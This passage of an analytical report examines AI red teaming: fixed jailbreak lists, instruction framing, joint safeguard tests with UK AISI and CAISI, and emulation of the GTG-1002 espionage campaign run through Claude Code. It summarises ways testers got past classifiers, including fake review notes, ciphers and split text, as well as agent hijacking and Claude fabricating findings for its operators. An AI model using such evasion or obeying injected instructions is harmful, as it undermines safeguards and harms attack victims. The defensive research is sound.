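If a developer trains a model on the attacks on a list, or on similar ones, the model's score on that list will improve, but its resistance to other attacks may not. Three of the defences that Nasr and colleagues beat had used examples of attacks in training. The attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% against MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers failed on 100% of the HarmBench requests, and StruQ failed every time. Years earlier, training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks had also done little against new ones, while generating fresh attacks throughout training did help.

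In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tested how well published attacks work against newer models. Recent papers on web-browsing agents had reported prompt-injection success rates of 42% to 98%. Saban rebuilt the techniques by hand as 56 templates and tried them on multi-step web tasks. None of the 140 attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded. Changing the models' instructions made no difference, so Saban concludes that the resistance comes from their training.

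He argues that companies have hardened their models mainly for browser tasks, where attackers have concentrated, and that the protection may not extend to other kinds of work. That would be training against the list on a large scale. But he also explains the high rates in earlier papers by their use of program-optimised attack text, which the papers often didn't publish. If so, his handmade versions lacked the text that made the originals work, and they might have failed even against a model with no special training. It isn't possible to tell from his result how much each explanation contributes.

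Saban calculates that the true success rate could be as high as 2.6% even after zero successes in 140 attempts. At that rate, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. The 2.6% limit applies only to attacks like the ones he tried.

Developers can make a list harder to train against by keeping it private or by varying its contents. The Korean set is private, so other companies cannot train on it, but its owner can. LLMON's developers used a program that turns 808 starting prompts into about 15,000 attacks through eight strategies. Most of these strategies alter the wording by simple rules, such as adding text before or after a request, and a developer could train a model to cope with those rules too. The Crescendo conversations are the exception, because the attacking model writes a new message in response to each reply.

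### What fixed lists do well

A developer would still be unwise to give up checklists, which are the best way to compare models because every model faces the same test. The drop from 59.4% for A.X K1 to 12.1% for A.X K2 can't be due to a tester performing worse on one day than another, since the prompts, settings and judge were the same. Chouldechova and colleagues liken unequal tests to a medical trial that compares survival after two years on one treatment with survival after three years on another. Adaptive tests easily produce such comparisons, because attackers spend more effort or skill on some targets than on others. Nasr and colleagues say that their own success rates are not necessarily comparable across defences.

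Cost also limits adaptive attacks and human red teaming. The test of PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign used a subset of 40 cases because running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have been too expensive. Li and colleagues estimate that human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks. A developer who updates a model every day can't assemble 500 contestants for each update, but can rerun every jailbreak it has ever repaired overnight to check whether the latest update has undone any of the repairs. Software engineers call this regression testing, and it only works with a fixed list.

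Fixed lists also show what testers tried. Anyone who reads a list with 60 prompts about weapons and none about fraud can see the gap. When a talented attacker spends a week on a chatbot and reports no success with fraud, it is much harder to know whether he tried the right attacks.

Finally, prompts on a fixed list can fool the judge only by accident, whereas an adaptive attacker that aims for a high score may get it by exploiting the judge's mistakes. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model against StruQ, it learned to repeat a phrase many times. This raised its score because language models tend to echo repeated text, but the higher score wasn't useful evidence about the defence. The researchers noticed this only because they read the attacks.

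A checklist result deserves more weight when a known jailbreak works than when none does. A working jailbreak is a real problem found with little effort, and scammers will probably find it too, since they also start with freely available jailbreaks. If nothing on the list works, the developer has ruled out only the laziest attackers.

### Instructions that act as a checklist

Replacing the checklist with skilled people or adaptive programs doesn't help much if their instructions tell them to look in only a few places. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how an exercise's instructions affect its results. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated, and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions.

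Four of these concern the text itself: how specific it is about the area of harm, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. Three concern the attackers' expertise, incentives and role in the work. The other six are the target, the rules of conduct, how results are evaluated, the reporting format, the limits on time or queries, and whether everyone works at the same time. Exercises vary widely on each. One asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single risk and divided it into subcategories.

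To measure the effects, the researchers took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three areas of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets in all. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the area, the intermediate version specified loss of life, and the narrowest asked for instructions for making a particular poison.

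An open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them with a standard automated method. The researchers ran these against five open models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Technical failures made some responses unusable, leaving 20,812 for analysis. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded each response from 1 to 10, and a grade of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
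|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, very specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Explicit definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Very broad and very specific instructions both succeeded more often than intermediate ones, but the advantage of very specific instructions came entirely from psychological harm, where the success rates were 20.7% for broad instructions, 16.0% for intermediate and 22.7% for very specific ones. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, success fell with each added level of detail. The drop was especially sharp for physical harm on GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, from 13.9% to about 5% as soon as the instructions went beyond the general area. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming an obviously dangerous goal triggers refusals that vaguer instructions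 avoid.

The results for examples and definitions are less certain. The researchers didn't add or remove these features, but compared the original texts that had them with those that lacked them. There were only five texts, and they also differ in other ways. Running thousands of attacks per document doesn't remove those differences, and Feffer and colleagues list this among their limitations. It is plausible that an example gives an attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition reminds a model of what it should refuse. But the attacker here was a language model given instructions originally written for people, and human testers might respond differently.

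None of these effects is large. Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the area of harm shifts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. Those factors would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%. The four features in the table together account for only about 6% of the variation in their statistical model. The researchers stress that the choice of instructions matters nearly as much as the choice of target, which is true in this experiment, but partly because the choice of target mattered little. The same patterns appeared when they repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

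Feffer and colleagues conclude more broadly that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that its instructions never mentioned. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because it counted successful attacks and not the kinds of failure they exposed, but the conclusion hardly needs an experiment. Suppose a chatbot company hires a red team and tells it to obtain a forged charity certificate. Even if the testers were ingenious, spent fifty turns on a single conversation, and worked without the investigators' knowledge, they would have no reason to ask for a raffle ticket layout.

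The same limit applies to testers who sit beside the defenders, copy a known fraud ring or choose their own methods, because freedom to choose methods doesn't help if someone else has set the goal too narrowly. Feffer and colleagues recommend that testers disclose their instructions along with their results. If publishing the exact wording would be dangerous, they suggest describing the instructions along the thirteen dimensions, so that readers can distinguish harms the testers couldn't produce from harms they were never asked to look for.

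## Collaborative exercises: attackers and defenders working together

In a collaborative exercise, attackers attack the system and report what they find, defenders repair the safeguards, and the cycle repeats. The attacks and the safeguards both change as each side learns from the other.

The best-documented collaborative exercises on AI systems involve two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Developers take part voluntarily. When CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST announced that the institute planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. On 12 September 2025, the two companies published accounts of the joint work and its findings.

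### Choosing the testers and the scope

An exercise starts with choosing what to attack. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early test results and know what the new model is likely to be good at. For each area, they try to identify the risk, who it would harm, and who or what would cause it. Outside testers can then narrow or widen the list.

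OpenAI chooses whom to recruit based on these areas. For GPT-4, it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act on its own and seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned about misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people, which call for testers with different experience. The recruits can be individual experts, academic groups or specialist firms. To discover unknown risks, OpenAI often gives them open-ended instructions. To test a known risk, it may specify the area, the imagined attacker and the format for reporting results.

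Joint tests of safeguards tend to be of the second kind. In 2025, UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks that would let users get help with biological misuse, as OpenAI's policies define it. Its team included specialists in red teaming and biosecurity. An exercise like this needs both, because someone who can get a chatbot to describe a laboratory procedure may not know whether the procedure would work.

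The two sides also have to agree on who may see the results. A new jailbreak is dangerous if it leaks, and so is a document explaining how the safeguards work, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend strict access controls. They also point out that testers often have research or business interests, and early access to a model can give them an unfair head start.

### What each kind of access makes possible

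Suppose a tester asks a chatbot for forty texts in which a daughter with a broken phone asks her parents for money, and the service refuses. An ordinary user would learn only that the request had failed, not whether the input classifier blocked it, the main model declined, or the output classifier stopped the texts after the model had written them. The tester's best next move depends on which happened. If the input classifier blocked the request, she should disguise the wording. If the output classifier blocked the answer, she should ask for the texts in a form the classifier won't recognise.

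**Classifier labels and scores** show the tester which layer stopped her. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes giving outside testers the classifiers' labels in real time. Anthropic gave government testers the scores, which are more useful. Suppose the tester's plain request scores 0.97 for harmfulness and the same request written as a radio play scores 0.71. The service blocks both, but she can see from the scores that the radio play came closer to getting through. Scores matter even more for an automated attacker, which uses them to choose which attempts to build on.

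**The monitor's reasoning** can show why a layer failed. In OpenAI's system, a fast classifier picks out conversations on sensitive topics and passes them to a second model, which reasons in writing about whether the content is forbidden. A tester who can read this reasoning might find that the monitor let the forty texts through because it treated them as dialogue in a play. She can use that finding to plan her next request, and OpenAI can use it to correct the monitor.

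According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave testers models at every level of protection, from no safeguards to the full set. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences.

Testers can also compare a jailbroken model's answers with those of an unprotected model, because some jailbreaks get a model to comply but impair it so badly that its answers are useless. OpenAI made a similar comparison using the best universal jailbreak that its automated attackers found for GPT-5.6 Sol. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak only slightly reduced the model's performance.

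Giving testers internal documents saves time. Anthropic shared the design of its safeguards, their known weaknesses, and its detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests. OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal guidance on biological misuse. Testers with these documents don't have to rediscover known faults or argue afterwards about whether an answer broke the rules.

Finally, a developer can **switch off some safeguards** so that testers can test others separately. OpenAI did this for UK AISI and also turned off account bans.

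When testers get access also matters. Ahmad and colleagues explain that testing a model without safeguards reveals its capabilities, but the results may be out of date by launch. A version tested before launch with all its safeguards is closer to the real product, but it may still lack policy enforcement and the staff who detect and respond to abuse. Only the live product includes all of these, and by then the public is using it. A developer that tests only before launch will therefore find account monitoring the hardest part to test, even if it gives testers extensive access.

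### Two accounts from 2025

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two exercises. In the longer one, UK AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week, and when the results of one round made it necessary, OpenAI built special configurations for the next.

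UK AISI's findings led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The repairs included changing the product's code, correcting how the system enforced OpenAI's policies, and training the classifiers further. OpenAI also kept a set of the universal jailbreaks UK AISI had found against OpenAI's monitors, and used it to measure whether the monitors were improving.

The tests of the complete product revealed a different kind of fault. In some configurations, harmful material could enter or leave the system without any moderation. Testing the classifiers more thoroughly would not have exposed this, because the material didn't pass through them. CYGNET's API had a similar gap.

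OpenAI reports that UK AISI judged the safeguards to be substantially stronger by the end. Bypassing the whole system now took sophisticated techniques, and attackers would trigger many warnings while developing them.

The other exercise, in July 2025, tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access to the product, which helped its team understand the design, and later attacked the released version. It found two new flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

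CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because the product's other protections would block an attack. After further analysis, the team found it could get past those protections by also hijacking the agent, which means feeding it instructions that make it act against its user. The combined attack worked about half the time. The team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of learning about them.

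A checklist would probably have missed this attack. It might have tested for ordinary software flaws and for hijacking, but the flaws looked harmless until someone combined them with a hijacked agent. The team also had to return to a result it had already dismissed, which is easier for people who understand the system and have time to think.

Anthropic reports that CAISI and UK AISI tested its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that monitor for jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers got past early versions by adding false notes, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the material. They also hid forbidden requests using ciphers and character substitutions, and broke harmful text into harmless-looking pieces scattered through a longer passage. A program they built to improve attacks automatically turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal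 one.

Anthropic describes patches or improved filters for most of these findings, but one led to a bigger change. The testers had developed a universal jailbreak that encoded a harmful conversation so that the classifiers couldn't detect it. Anthropic decided that blocking this one encoding wouldn't be enough, so it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks.

Anthropic doesn't say how long any of these attacks took or how many jailbreaks the testers found, so its account is better evidence of the kinds of faults joint testing can find than of how secure the classifiers became.

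### Results from 2026

OpenAI's documents from 2026 are less encouraging. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, it developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak drew forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but it misconfigured the version it gave UK AISI, so the institute couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked.

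OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified. This is useful, but it doesn't replace a check by the testers who had just broken the system, who never got a proper attempt at the repaired version.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round up to its launch in July 2026, often within hours. Some supported long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and didn't appear to make the model worse at public tests of offensive hacking. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak before launch, and reports that UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

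Four private red-teaming organisations tested the same safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. Their special connection behaved like the product but also showed them the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels. OpenAI says that it dealt with everything they found before launch. Even if that is true, many jailbreaks could remain undiscovered, as UK AISI's forecast implies.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

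Since UK AISI's experts have jailbroken every system they tested, the time they needed is more informative than a success rate. The table lists figures from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers systems released up to October 2025, alongside those from Davies's talk and OpenAI's documents.

| System | Forbidden area | Expert time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading system, unnamed | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | UK AISI |
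| Leading system released six months later, unnamed | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | UK AISI |
| One model, unnamed | Biological misuse | About 5 hours | Davies |
| The same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes | Davies |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber misuse | 6 hours | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyber misuse | Often within hours | OpenAI |

The first two rows differ in the kind of attack as well as the time. The expert found and used a publicly known weakness on the earlier system, while the later system required an unpublished jailbreak. Once the experts had an attack, it worked about equally well on both systems. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a jailbreak like the later one, whereas a novice could presumably have copied the ten-minute attack.

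Davies's two figures come from a single model, so a general improvement in the technology can't explain the gap between them. He attributes the gap to the companies' investment in a narrow set of biological requests. UK AISI also found evidence that more capable models aren't automatically safer. It compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

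The table isn't a reliable ranking, because the times depend on the testers' access and experience. UK AISI often works with far more information than a criminal would have, and OpenAI says that outside testers who return for successive launches build up knowledge of its safeguards. If a returning team takes six hours to break each of two successive versions, the safeguards may have improved as fast as the team did. A newcomer might have needed ten hours for the first version and thirty for the second.

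Even the longest time here is about one working day, which is a considerable obstacle for someone acting on impulse but a small one for an organised group, especially if one member can find the jailbreak and share it with the others.

### Why developers work this way

The simplest advantage of working together is speed. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a day because CAISI reported them immediately. If CAISI had saved them for a final report, users would have been exposed for longer. Before a launch, quick reports also leave time for another round of attacks.

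Working together for months also allows deeper testing. During critical periods, Anthropic had daily communication channels and frequent technical discussions with the government testers. Anthropic credits this sustained contact with uncovering more complex vulnerabilities than a single evaluation would. It regards bug bounties as a complement because they bring in many reports from a wide range of people, while a specialist team can look for subtle faults that take detailed knowledge to find.

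The third advantage is that the testers can check the repairs. The simplest check is to repeat the same attack. With the safeguards blocking, OpenAI's automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol at first succeeded on 10.0% of the CyberGym tasks, and after further work on the safeguards it succeeded on 0%. A human team can also try variations on the attack, which is a much better test of whether the developer has repaired the underlying fault or only blocked one example of it.

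The findings also remain useful after the exercise ends. Ahmad and colleagues report that, for DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate many more prompts like those red-teamers had written, then turned the results into automatic tests for misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI could run these tests on later versions with much less effort than the human exercise required. For Astra, OpenAI also ran regression tests on jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

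### The developer's control over the test

Critics can reasonably object that the developer controls nearly everything about these exercises, including who gets access, which version they attack, what requests they test, when the product launches and what the public hears about it. For example, OpenAI misconfigured UK AISI's version of GPT-5.5, which left the institute unable to check the repairs, though nothing suggests that OpenAI did so on purpose.

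The public record also depends heavily on the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the most detailed descriptions of the 2025 exercises, and NIST's (2025) summary of CAISI's part in them refers readers to the companies' posts for the security improvements. UK AISI publishes its own findings, but its trends report leaves most systems unnamed and is explicitly not intended to compare developers, so readers can't learn from it which company's safeguards lasted ten minutes.

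The best reply is that the companies have published some unflattering results. OpenAI chose to tell its customers that UK AISI had beaten GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round and expected to do so again. Refusing to cooperate would make outside testers more independent, but they would know much less, because they couldn't read a monitor's reasoning or attack an unreleased prototype without the developer's help.

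OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what outside assessments should disclose, including the system tested, the tools it had, the testers' methods and resources, and the checks on the results. If companies applied this list to joint safeguard tests, readers could tell whether a six-hour result came from one person with a public account or a team with full access.

Disclosure still leaves open what should happen after a bad result. For GPT-5.6, an internal group reviewed the evidence on the safeguards and made a recommendation, and OpenAI then decided that the safeguards were good enough for launch. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in 2024, said that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way of holding companies to account for the risks it finds. For example, a regulator might require that an informed expert need at least forty hours to find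 any universal jailbreak for cyber misuse. Joint testing could then show whether a product met the standard, and the developer would have less room to decide that its own result was acceptable.

### Attacks that follow the developer's fears

A company's documents save testers time but also influence where they look. Anthropic says its documents helped government testers focus on "high-value testing areas" instead of searching blindly. This is efficient if the company has identified the right areas. But a company's list of prohibited requests has gaps, like any checklist, and testers who work through it will tend to strengthen the parts of the service that were already strongest.

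In Davies's figures, safeguards held for five hours against biological misuse but ten minutes against other harms, which is roughly what one would expect if companies and testers had concentrated on biology. That may be the right priority, since a biological weapon could kill far more people than a fraud. But the five-hour result is a poor basis for saying that the service as a whole is hard to misuse.

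One answer is to give some testers no list. Open-ended red teaming has uncovered problems that nobody had asked about. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered, so OpenAI developed safeguards and tests for this behaviour. Ahmad and colleagues also say that outside experts can help redefine the areas a test covers after it begins.

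This is a good reply to the objection for collaboration in general, but a weaker one for the exercises with government institutes, because a search for universal jailbreaks needs a set of forbidden requests to measure success against. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, it used requests that OpenAI supplied.

### Repairs that fit one team's attacks

A developer that spends three months fixing one team's findings may end up with safeguards that are good at stopping that team. The 0% result on OpenAI's automated jailbreak applies to only one attack, and in the same document, UK AISI's experts kept finding new attacks after the company fixed the old ones. Long relationships make experienced testers efficient, but they could make the problem worse because the testers may keep returning to the techniques they know best.

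Developers have three partial solutions. They can fix a whole class of faults instead of a single example, as Anthropic did when it restructured its safeguards. They can employ several teams, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6, in the hope that the teams' habits differ. They can also reserve some attackers whose work is never used in training.

OpenAI used the last method for Astra. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak set came from an automated attacker whose output the company hadn't used to train the model. It also tested Astra against adaptive, multi-turn attackers that it had held out of training and that differed considerably from the ones used in training. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests. The fixed-set comparison is somewhat biased in Astra's favor, because the attackers wrote those prompts specifically to beat earlier models. The multi-turn result is better evidence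 that the improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks.

OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the attacks and the model are still both OpenAI's own. A stronger test would be to bring in a new human team after the last repair, give it the same access as the old team, and compare how long each team takes to find a jailbreak. If the new team quickly found one that the old team had missed, the developer would know that its repairs had been too narrow.

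### No test of detection

The most serious limitation of collaboration is that it removes the conditions under which account investigators normally work. With bans disabled, UK AISI could keep trying without losing its accounts. OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers wouldn't have this advantage or the inside information, and that some of the failures the institute found would be much harder for them to reach.

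OpenAI replies that the exercise is still informative about detection. Near the end, UK AISI triggered many warnings while developing its attacks, which suggests that monitoring would have flagged a real attacker and eventually led to a ban. This is reasonable evidence about the automatic part of the system. A developer could strengthen it by applying its usual rules to the logged warnings and calculating when it would have closed each account, much as Clymer and colleagues propose.

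The calculation would still describe attackers who knew they were safe from a ban. Someone who expected a ban might develop most of the attack on an open model at home, where nobody is watching, or divide the work among twenty accounts so that none attracted much attention. A joint exercise could therefore produce many more warnings than a careful criminal would.

A joint exercise also can't show what people would do with the warnings. Suppose the fraud ring's accounts set off thirty warnings on a Friday afternoon. The exercise can show that the system sent them to the right queue, but not whether an investigator would have read them before Monday.

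## Emulation: copying a known attacker

In adversary emulation, a red team copies a real attacker instead of following its own habits. Investigators work out what the attacker did and write a profile, which the testers use to choose their methods and carry them out in the same order. At each step, the testers record which layers of the safeguards stopped them and which missed them.

### From an investigation to a profile

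A profile describes the attacker's goals, skill, money, time and tools. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends updating profiles often and basing them on a service's own logs and on threat intelligence, which is what investigators have learned about real attackers.

A well-documented candidate for emulation is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the group using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

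Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) divides the operation into six phases. The operators chose a target and persuaded Claude to help. Claude then surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and tested them, used stolen credentials to move through the network, extracted and sorted data, and documented everything so that another team could take over. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators' part was mostly to approve the move from one phase to the next. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours, and the approval then took 2 to 10 minutes.

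The group got past Claude's training with two deceptions. The operators claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, and their software divided the attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually. The deceptions worked until the sustained activity triggered detection.

A red team could turn Anthropic's account into a profile like this one, with some gaps to fill by guesswork.

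| Part of the profile | What Anthropic reports | What testers would have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stealing intelligence from chosen companies and governments | How the group picked its targets |
| Skill | Professional coordination, and software that directs many copies of Claude | How much the group knew about Claude's safeguards |
| Budget | "Well-resourced" | Any actual figure, and the number of accounts |
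| Time | Work that continued across sessions over several days | How long the campaign ran before detection |
| Tools | Mostly open-source security tools, connected by custom software | Whether other AI services did part of the work |
| Way past the safeguards | A false identity and divided tasks | How many other approaches failed first |

The testers' guesses can change the result. If the real group spread its work over forty accounts and the testers use two, each test account will look far more suspicious than the originals did, and the developer will overestimate its chances of catching the group.

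A more recent case suggests that a profile should also include how the attacker responds to detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group linked to Russian espionage, GTG-20006, whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. Testers who copied only the malware that investigators found would miss this rewriting, which was the group's most important habit.

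In another case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid, stole the keys that companies use to connect to AI services. An attacker used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The AI company that issued the key would have seen what looked like requests from a genuine business customer. A red team that opens new accounts for its test would probably be easier to spot.

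### Running the attack in order

To copy GTG-1002, a developer would first need practice networks with planted weaknesses and fake data, so that no real people are harmed. The testers would then work through the six phases, noting in each whether the model refused, whether a classifier blocked anything, whether the monitoring system flagged an account, and how many requests they had made by then. If the investigators didn't know about the exercise, the testers could also measure how long the investigators took to react.

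The order and pace matter because the group's individual requests looked innocent. If the testers sent thirty of its tasks from thirty accounts over a month, they would mainly be testing whether the model answers innocent-looking questions. To test the monitoring system fairly, they would have to send the tasks in sequence, from linked accounts, at roughly the group's speed, which peaked at several operations per second.

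If the model detects the false identity on the first day, the control group could give the testers a leg-up, a version of the model that doesn't refuse, so they can go on to the later phases.

The developer also has to decide how literally to copy the attack. In 2025, Claude often overstated its findings to GTG-1002's operators and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes could get further with the same instructions. Repeating the 2025 instructions exactly is a good way to compare models. But if the developer wants to know what the group could do today, the testers should keep the group's goals and habits and adapt the instructions to the new model.

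### Cataloguing the methods

ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI models, a counterpart to its ATT&CK catalogue. Both divide attacks into tactics, which are stages such as reconnaissance, and techniques, which are ways of completing a stage. Each technique has an ID, so two teams can be sure they mean the same one. A jailbreak, for example, is AML.T0054 in ATLAS.

Microsoft's AI red team uses both catalogues. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme the team developed over more than 80 operations. It breaks each attack or failure into the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness that made it possible and the impact. Here are two of the team's cases.

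| Part of the scheme | Automated scam | User in distress |
|---|---|---|
| System | Leading language model | Chatbot |
| Actor | Scammer | Person who is depressed or considering self-harm |
| Methods | Jailbreak the model, then connect it to speech software so that it can talk to a victim | Hold a variety of long conversations in the role of this person |
| Weakness | Insufficient safety training | Improper safety training |
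| Impact | Victim loses money or has their identity stolen | User's mental health suffers |

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the impact, which comes last in the scheme, and working backwards through the ways an attacker could cause it. For the family-impersonation ring, a red team would start with a parent sending money to a stranger and ask which earlier steps require a chatbot.

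The scam exercise is only loosely an emulation, because Microsoft's scammer is a plausible type of criminal and the paper doesn't connect him to any documented case. The team showed that such a scam was possible, but emulating GTG-1002 would give better evidence of how a service handles a particular attacker.

Microsoft also emulates users who aren't attackers, such as the distressed user and ordinary users who run into failures by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when the user didn't try to get it. To look for gender bias in an image generator, for example, the team wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without stating their sex. It ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

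A catalogue of attackers' methods fits these cases poorly. Microsoft's entry for the distressed user lists "Defense Evasion" among the tactics, although someone who tells a chatbot about a death in the family isn't evading anything. The actor is the useful part of the scheme here, because specifying one requires testers to decide who is talking to the chatbot and what that person needs.

Catalogues can also leave out what makes an attacker dangerous. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used ATT&CK to classify the techniques of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They also gave each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's threat profile, how much the AI contributed, and the actual or potential damage.

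GTG-1002 scored 100, but it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the software that let Claude link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. A red team that worked through the 30 techniques one by one would have copied a fairly ordinary criminal. Because ATT&CK has no number for the way an attacker combines techniques, the profile also needs to describe this in plain language.

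### How often AI red teams copy real attackers

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams rarely model real attackers. They draw on an earlier review, by many of the same researchers, of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on red teaming computer networks. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the network papers did. The AI papers reported no work on several standard stages of a network exercise: agreeing the scope and goals, scanning the target, analysing its weaknesses, and exploiting ordinary software. These are the stages in which a team decides whom to copy and looks for the easiest way in.

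This is better evidence about what researchers publish than about what red teams do. An academic who invents a jailbreak has no client to agree a scope with, and a company may do all of this work without writing a paper. Microsoft's team, for example, scanned an AI video service and found an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems through a specially made video file.

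The criticism is more persuasive against jailbreak research. Sinha and colleagues complain that much of it pursues small gains in attack success rate and ignores easier ways to get the same material, such as a web search. A fraudster who can copy a convincing text from a forum has no reason to jailbreak a model.

They recommend that red teams write down a threat model (who is attacking, with what means and to what end) and stick to it, then concentrate on the weaknesses that are most damaging and most likely to attract an attacker. Red teams and their hosts should also agree on rules of engagement covering scope, limits and who will disclose what. One of their examples shows why disclosure matters. Researchers found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models and told the company, which fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same flaw. An attack that one company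 has already dealt with can therefore be an excellent one to emulate at another.

Other people think that AI needs its own testing methods. Peterson (2025), a marketing manager at the AI security company TrojAI, argues in the post *AI Red Teaming* that AI models can behave unpredictably and that the risks are hard to detect with standard tests. Some researchers also want separate reporting centres and bug bounties for AI flaws. Sinha and colleagues accept many of the differences, including that AI failures are often hard to explain and that many have no known fix. But they reply that attackers don't care whether a flaw is in the model or in the software around it, so a red team that tests only one isn't copying a real attacker.

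That is a good reply for attacks on AI products, such as CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which combined software flaws with a hijacked model. It is less convincing for misuse. The members of the family-impersonation ring are the AI company's customers, not intruders, and their victims are people outside the company. Network red teams have mainly been concerned with harm to organisations, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. AI red teams can borrow the practice of writing profiles from network red teams, but will probably have to work out for themselves how to recognise a fraud in a series of polite requests for help with a text message.

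### Measuring the cost of misuse

A profile can also help a developer decide whether its safeguards are good enough. Developers usually make this judgment through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases based on a model not being capable enough to be dangerous from those based on safeguards preventing people from misusing a capable one.

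The safety case that Clymer and colleagues wrote for their hypothetical developer is of the second kind. The attacker in it is a novice who works alone, has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that its AI assistant doesn't raise the risk of such harm above a chosen threshold. The argument rests on three claims:

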